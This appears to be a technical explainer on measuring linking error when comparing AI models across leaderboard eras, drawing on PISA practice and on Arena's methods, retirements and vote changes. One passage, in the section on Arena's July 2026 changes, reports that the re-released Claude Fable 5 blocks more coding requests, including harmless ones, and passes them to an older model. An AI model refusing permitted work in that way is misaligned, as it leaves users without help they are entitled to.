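Leaderboards often estimate their error with a *bootstrap*. The software draws votes at random from the dataset, with replacement, until it has a new dataset of the same size. It then refits the scores to the new dataset, repeats both steps many times, and measures how much the scores vary.

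Resampling the votes gives too small an error for a link because every resampled dataset has the same anchors. In the four-anchor example, it gives the shift a standard error of about 12 Elo points, which is how much the shift would vary if the same anchors received new votes. This error doesn't include how much the shift would change with other, equally suitable anchors.

The analyst can instead resample the anchors, keeping each anchor's votes together. Each round draws four anchors from the original four, with replacement. About a third of the rounds leave out the fourth anchor, while others include it more than once. The shift then has a standard deviation of 23 points. With so few anchors this is slightly too low, and multiplying it by √(4/3) gives 26 points, more than twice the error from resampling votes. This figure already includes the chance variation in the anchors' votes, so the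 analyst doesn't need to add the error from resampling votes to it.

Four anchors give only a rough estimate of their spread, so a 95% interval should use a multiplier of about 3.2 instead of the usual 1.96. This makes the shift uncertain by about 84 points either way. The anchors can also agree by luck. Without the fourth one, their spread implies an error of 5 points, but vote noise alone implies 14, so it is safer to report the larger figure.

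Each resample should include or exclude all anchors from one developer as a group. Resampling can't account for drift that all the anchors share, so a held-out test is still necessary.

### Keep three kinds of error separate

The total error of a comparison between eras has three parts:

- *Sampling error* comes from the limited number of votes for each model within its own era.
- *Linking error* comes from the conversion between eras, including the choice of anchors.
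- *Accumulated error* builds up when a comparison passes through several links.

Suppose each model's score has a sampling error of 9 Elo points within its era, and each link has an error of 26 points. If all these errors are independent, the square of the total error is the sum of their squares.

| Comparison | Sampling error | Linking error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models from the same era | 13 | 0 | 13 |
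| One old model and one new model | 13 | 26 | 29 |
| Average of 50 old models and average of 50 new ones | 2 | 26 | 26 |
| Two models three links apart | 13 | 45 | 47 |

Averaging over more models reduces the sampling error but not the linking error, because an error in the link shifts every new model by the same amount. The error given for three links holds only if their individual errors are unrelated. If each link overstated progress by 26 points, the total would be 78 points too high.

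A single error bar beside each model isn't enough, because the linking error affects some comparisons and cancels out in others. If the link includes a slope, its error grows with distance from the anchors, so the analyst should calculate it at the scores of the models being compared.

### How PISA reports linking error

PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, is a good model for reporting these errors. Its questions change between assessments, so it has to link each assessment to the earlier ones. OECD's *Changes in performance and equity in education between 2018 and 2022* combines the errors from the sample of students and schools, the limited precision of the test, and the link between separately scaled tests. It also reports the linking error on its own for each subject.

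| Subject | Change in OECD average, 2018 to 2022 | Linking error | 95% margin from linking alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Down almost 15 points | 2.24 | ±4.4 |
| Reading | Down about 10 points | 1.47 | ±2.9 |
| Science | No significant change | 1.61 | ±3.2 |

The fall in mathematics is far too large for linking error to explain, but a 4-point change would be within the margin even if every student had taken the test. Such small changes are common. From 2000 to 2018, half of the changes in countries' mathematics scores between consecutive assessments were smaller than 6.2 points.

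The OECD applies the same linking error to a single country, a subgroup or the average of all members, because the error does not depend on the number of students. It notes that the error tends to be larger for comparisons with earlier assessments. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*, which covers the latest round, explains that comparisons over time still include linking error because each assessment changes some of its content, framework or delivery.

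OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) describes how to calculate it. Statisticians estimate each country's average for an earlier assessment twice, once with the original question difficulties and once with difficulties re-estimated using later data. If *M*₁ and *M*₂ are a country's two averages and there are *G* countries, the basic formula is

linking error = √( Σ (*M*₁ − *M*₂)² / *G* )

PISA replaces this with a more robust measure of spread, so that a few unusual countries can't dominate the result. For AI models, an analyst could score the old models twice, once from the old votes alone and once from a joint fit with the new votes, then align the two sets of scores and measure how much each model's score changed.

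This calculation misses any error that moves every country equally, because PISA lines up the two sets of results before comparing them, so the differences average zero across countries. For a link between AI generations, that could be the largest error. Robitzsch and Lüdtke, in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA*, focus instead on how much a trend varies with the choice of test questions, which is closer to resampling anchors. PISA's practice of publishing the linking error as a separate figure is worth copying, but resampled anchors and held-out votes are a better way to calculate it for preference data.

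### A reporting checklist

A report of a link between eras should include:

- the exact model versions, the dates of both datasets, and the number of votes that connect them
- the equating method, the curve, and the target mix of prompts and judges
- each anchor's own shift, and the reason for dropping any anchor
- the largest change from leaving out one anchor or one developer's anchors
- any disagreement between independent routes
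- the result of the held-out test, with the number of votes and the smallest error it could reliably detect
- the fewest votes whose removal would change the main conclusion
- the results with another curve and another prompt mix
- the sampling error, the linking error and the total, for each comparison that the report makes.

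## How the Arena leaderboard links retired and current models

Arena (formerly LMArena) is the largest public attempt to put several generations of models on one scale. It pools the votes from all years in one Bradley-Terry fit, rather than calculating a shift or slope between years. Any model that was live in two periods therefore acts as an anchor, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

### One fit for every year

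The site first used the Elo method from chess, which updates ratings after every vote and suits players whose strength changes. In December 2023, LMSYS switched to a Bradley-Terry fit to get more stable ratings. Each model now has one score for its whole history, and the order of the votes does not affect it.

When Arena retires a model, its old votes stay in the data used to fit the scores. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explained this in August 2025, when the site began including battles with unlisted models in its published vote counts. The scores didn't change, because Arena already used those battles to help estimate the strength of the listed opponents.

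The fit counts a tie as half a win for each side, as Huang and colleagues describe.

Arena fixes the zero point of its scale by holding Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, at 1114. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* says that this makes scores comparable across time periods. It removes the arbitrary constant from the scores, but it can't keep the prompts or voters the same. Mixtral also seems to have stopped appearing in battles long ago. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the site, lists the public models that its team met in 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, and Mixtral is not among them. The score gap between Mixtral and a 2026 model therefore depends on a chain of battles involving other models.

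The displayed scores mean little without the anchor model. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's introduction to the open-source code behind the leaderboard, includes an example that fits 140,000 votes from 2025 and gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 1124. The example sets no anchor model, so this score is on a different scale from Mixtral's 1114, and the 10-point gap doesn't measure how much better Gemini is.

Each new fit of the leaderboard can change old scores, because it uses new votes and sometimes new rules for filtering them. Comparing two models on the same edition is therefore safer than comparing a score published in 2023 with one published in 2026.

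### Which models stay in the battles

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, sets out the current rules for retiring models. Arena may retire a model that is no longer public, has a newer version, or has several cheaper, better rivals. An earlier version of the rule, quoted in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, mentioned a minimum of 3,000 votes and required two newer models in the series or more than three providers with better offers. The current wording allows Arena to retire a model sooner, which can shorten the period in which that model links old models to new ones.

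Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing in a battle, but Arena raises the chance for new and leading ones. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard.

These rules don't require Arena to keep an old model in the battles as an anchor. The retirement rule also tends to remove a model soon after its successor arrives, so some of the votes that connect generations are between closely related models. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that votes between versions of one model are 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. At that rate, a 50-point gap on the leaderboard would look like 68 points in direct votes. Votes against unrelated models weaken this effect.

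### Reweighting and wider intervals

In July 2025, Arena began weighting battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear, so rare ones count more. It wanted to treat all models fairly, since new models start with few votes and retired ones can't get any more.

Suppose a model has 900 votes against one opponent and 100 against another of similar strength. If each pair of models gets the same total weight, a vote from the smaller set counts nine times as much as one from the larger set. The 1,000 votes then carry about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. Arena accordingly reported wider confidence intervals after the change.

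Arena also replaced the bootstrap with a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation. The formula accounts for the weights but, like the bootstrap, does not account for drift in the anchors.

Wider intervals produce more ties in the ranking. Arena now shows a range of possible ranks beside each model. A model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and two models are tied if their ranges overlap.

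### Changes in how people vote

An interface launched in May 2025 lets visitors continue a conversation after voting. Two newly drawn models then answer the next question, and both see the winning answer from the previous round. About 30% of votes in LMArena's 2025 data came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score. Models that retired before the interface launched have only first-round votes, so comparing them with current models combines two ways of voting.

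In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. Votes from these battles have counted towards the leaderboards since 12 May. Arena found two biases in them, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same developer as the earlier answers. It added a term for each to the fit, much as it does for style. One way to write the result, with model *i* on the left, is

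log-odds that *i* beats *j* = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + *β*₁*D* + *β*₂*O*

Here *D* is 1 in a direct-chat battle and 0 otherwise. *O* is 1 if only *i* shares a developer with the earlier answers, −1 if only *j* does, and 0 otherwise.

These terms don't correct for the different prompts in direct chats, which are longer, harder and more often about coding. They also don't correct for the difference in scale that arises because users in these battles can only choose a winner or skip, and Arena discards the skips. Suppose people prefer the better model's answer in 55% of cases, prefer the other model's in 25%, and see no difference in 20%. In an ordinary battle, where a tie counts as half a win, the better model scores 65% and leads by 108 Elo points. If everyone who sees no difference skips, it scores 69% and leads by 137.

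On 12 July 2026, Arena also restricted the scores of one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to votes from 1 July onwards on the Code, Vision, Document and Search leaderboards. The changelog gives no reason, but the service had changed while keeping the same name. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the re-released version blocks more coding requests, including harmless ones, and passes them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Its score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the original version had also handed over requests, on about 8% of tasks when the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated it.

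Arena was right to separate the two versions, because one score can't describe both. It could also have kept the June votes by treating the original version as a separate, unlisted model, since those votes still provide information about its opponents. The July entry doesn't mention the Text leaderboard, which Fable 5 joined on 10 June. If Fable 5's Text score still includes June votes, it averages the two versions.

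### How many models had retired?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* drew on about 2 million battles, published leaderboards and its researchers' own observations. It classed 205 of 243 public models as "silently deprecated", meaning that Arena had cut their share of battles to almost nothing without announcing it. These models averaged 10 or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Arena officially listed only 47 models as retired.

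The figure of 205 probably includes some models from the official list, because the study's percentages for each type of licence add up to about 205 only if they cover both official and silent retirements. That would leave roughly 167 silent retirements, still more than three times the number of models on the official list.

The Arena had retired almost 90% of open models from its battles, compared with 80% of proprietary models. Retiring open models wastes durable anchors for linking eras.

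### How much did the prompts change?

Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 8.8% a year later and 15.7% in December 2024. English fell from over 80% to nearly 50%.

The public data behind these figures end in August 2024. The later data come from battles involving models from Cohere, where several of the study's authors worked. This restriction probably matters little, since visitors write their first prompt without knowing which models will answer. In LMArena's own data from mid-2025, too, only slightly more than half of prompts were in English.

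A change of this size can affect a link. Suppose an anchor does 200 Elo points better against its rivals in Russian than in English. Raising the share of Russian prompts from 1% to 15.7% would make the anchor look about 29 points stronger. New models compared with old ones through that anchor would look about 29 points too weak.

LMArena also found substantial increases in coding prompts, which made up 26% of recent prompts, and hard prompts, which made up 37%. Part of the rise in hard prompts may come from a new AI classifier. In LMArena's tests, the old classifier found 48.7% of the hard prompts, and 77.2% of the prompts it labelled hard were hard. The new one found 59.9%, and 79.1% of its labels were correct. The new classifier would therefore label about 20% more prompts as hard in the same set. By the same calculation, it would label half as many as instruction following.

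Not everything changed, however. The influence of style on votes stayed fairly stable over time.

### A simulated retirement

*The Leaderboard Illusion* used a simulation to show how retirement and changing prompts can distort a ranking. Four models, A to D, were compared in 1,000 battles mostly on one type of task, then in another 1,000 in which a second type gradually became dominant. Each pair's win rate differed between the two types. B, for example, beat D 90% of the time on the first but only 20% on the second.

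In one version, all four models took part throughout, while in the other, D retired after the first 1,000 battles. D's retirement lowered the ranks of A and D and raised those of B and C. D left before the tasks that suited it became common, and B's wins over D on earlier tasks still counted in B's favor.

This shows that the problem can occur, but not how large it is on the real leaderboard. Few real models are likely to go from losing 90% of their battles against a rival to winning 80%.

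### Does reweighting keep the scores unbiased?

Arena says its reweighting keeps scores "unbiased" whatever chance it gives each model of appearing. The study published the simulation's win rates, so readers can use them to test this claim.

The table uses a simplified version in which the first 1,000 battles are all on the first task and the rest are all on the second. It shows the scores a Bradley-Terry fit would give on average, in Elo points relative to A. In the last column, every pair of models has the same total weight, as it would after reweighting by frequency.

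| Model | D stays | D retires, all votes count equally | D retires, all pairs count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −9 | +22 | +56 |
| C | −84 | −46 | −28 |
| D | −66 | −185 | −168 |

Reweighting doesn't restore the correct order. It increases B's false lead over A, because it gives more weight to the relatively few battles against D, all of which were on the first task.

Arena's claim holds in a narrower sense. If two models meet more often only because Arena shows them more often, reweighting stops the extra battles from dominating the fit. But reweighting can't change what people asked in those battles, so old votes still reflect old prompts, whatever their weight.

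Reweighting also can't help with pairs of models that could never be compared directly, such as a 2023 model and a 2026 model. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly and the prompts never changed, the fit would be right on average with or without the weights, and reweighting would only make it less precise.

Weighting votes by prompt type, or fitting each type separately, would address the cause more directly. Arena already publishes leaderboards for categories such as coding and for several languages. Even these can't show how D would have done on the second task in the simplified version, because D never attempted it.

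### A simulated broken graph

In another simulation, *The Leaderboard Illusion* gave seven models true ratings from 1000 to 1450 and generated 2,000 battles. When any model could be paired with any other, the fitted ranking matched the true one. When each model could be paired with only some of the others, the four lowest-rated models were ranked in the wrong order.

The study describes the restricted graph as "sparse" and "disconnected", but more votes could correct the ranking only if the graph was still connected. Chance could also explain some of the errors, because several of these models were only about 50 points apart. If the 2,000 votes were spread evenly over a chain of six links, the estimated gap between two models three links apart would have a standard error of about 33 points.

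The study cites Ford's condition and warns that model retirements could break up Arena's graph. Its simulation was designed to include such a break, but the study does not report one in Arena's real votes.

### Arena's reply

LMArena promised in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* to mark retired models clearly. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* then announced a public list of models retired from 15 June 2025 onwards, which the current policy keeps. The list answers the complaint about silent retirement, at least for models retired since that date.

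The reply doesn't address the changing prompts, the two simulations, or the risk of a broken graph. The reweighting introduced in July 2025 deals with unequal numbers of votes, so it doesn't address them either.

Most of the reply concerns private testing, in which a developer tries several unreleased versions of a model and publishes only the best. The study argued that this inflates scores, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. For 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, its formula gives a boost of about 18 points. LMArena estimates the effect at around 11 points and says it disappears as new votes arrive.

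The study's larger estimate of about 56 points assumes that the versions really differ in quality, so much of that gain would come from choosing a better model. The researchers also submitted one model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so LMArena is right that chance can explain the difference. In any case, a boost of 11 points is small compared with the errors that drift can cause over several years.

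### How strongly do the votes connect old and new models?

The battles that the study's team observed in early 2025 suggest that Arena's graph was still connected then. They included four models with names dated August 2024 or earlier (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o-mini, Grok-2 and Grok-2-mini) and models released in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.5.

Suppose each of the four anchor models took part in 1% of 100,000 battles, always against newer models about 200 points stronger. (Their actual shares on their busiest days in the sample ranged from 1.7% to 5.6%.) Those 4,000 votes could connect the two groups with a standard error of about 6 Elo points. Drift would add a larger error, about 17 points if each of the four anchors drifted independently by about 35. A comparison between 2023 and 2026 that needed three such links would have an error of about 30 points.

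The released votes don't allow a full check. The large public collection runs from April 2023 to August 2024, and the later release of 140,000 votes covers 17 April to 25 July 2025. An outside analyst can look for models that appear in both, but can't trace the connections through the nearly eight months between them or to the models of 2026. In its earlier policy, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. The current policy says only that Arena shares portions of its data from time to time.

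If Arena released the model names, dates and results of all battles, outsiders could measure every connection, even without the text of the conversations. Arena could also test the link by bringing back a few retired open models. A strong one such as Llama 3.1 405B, matched against the weaker current models, would be a better choice than Mixtral, which would lose almost every vote to a leading model of 2026.
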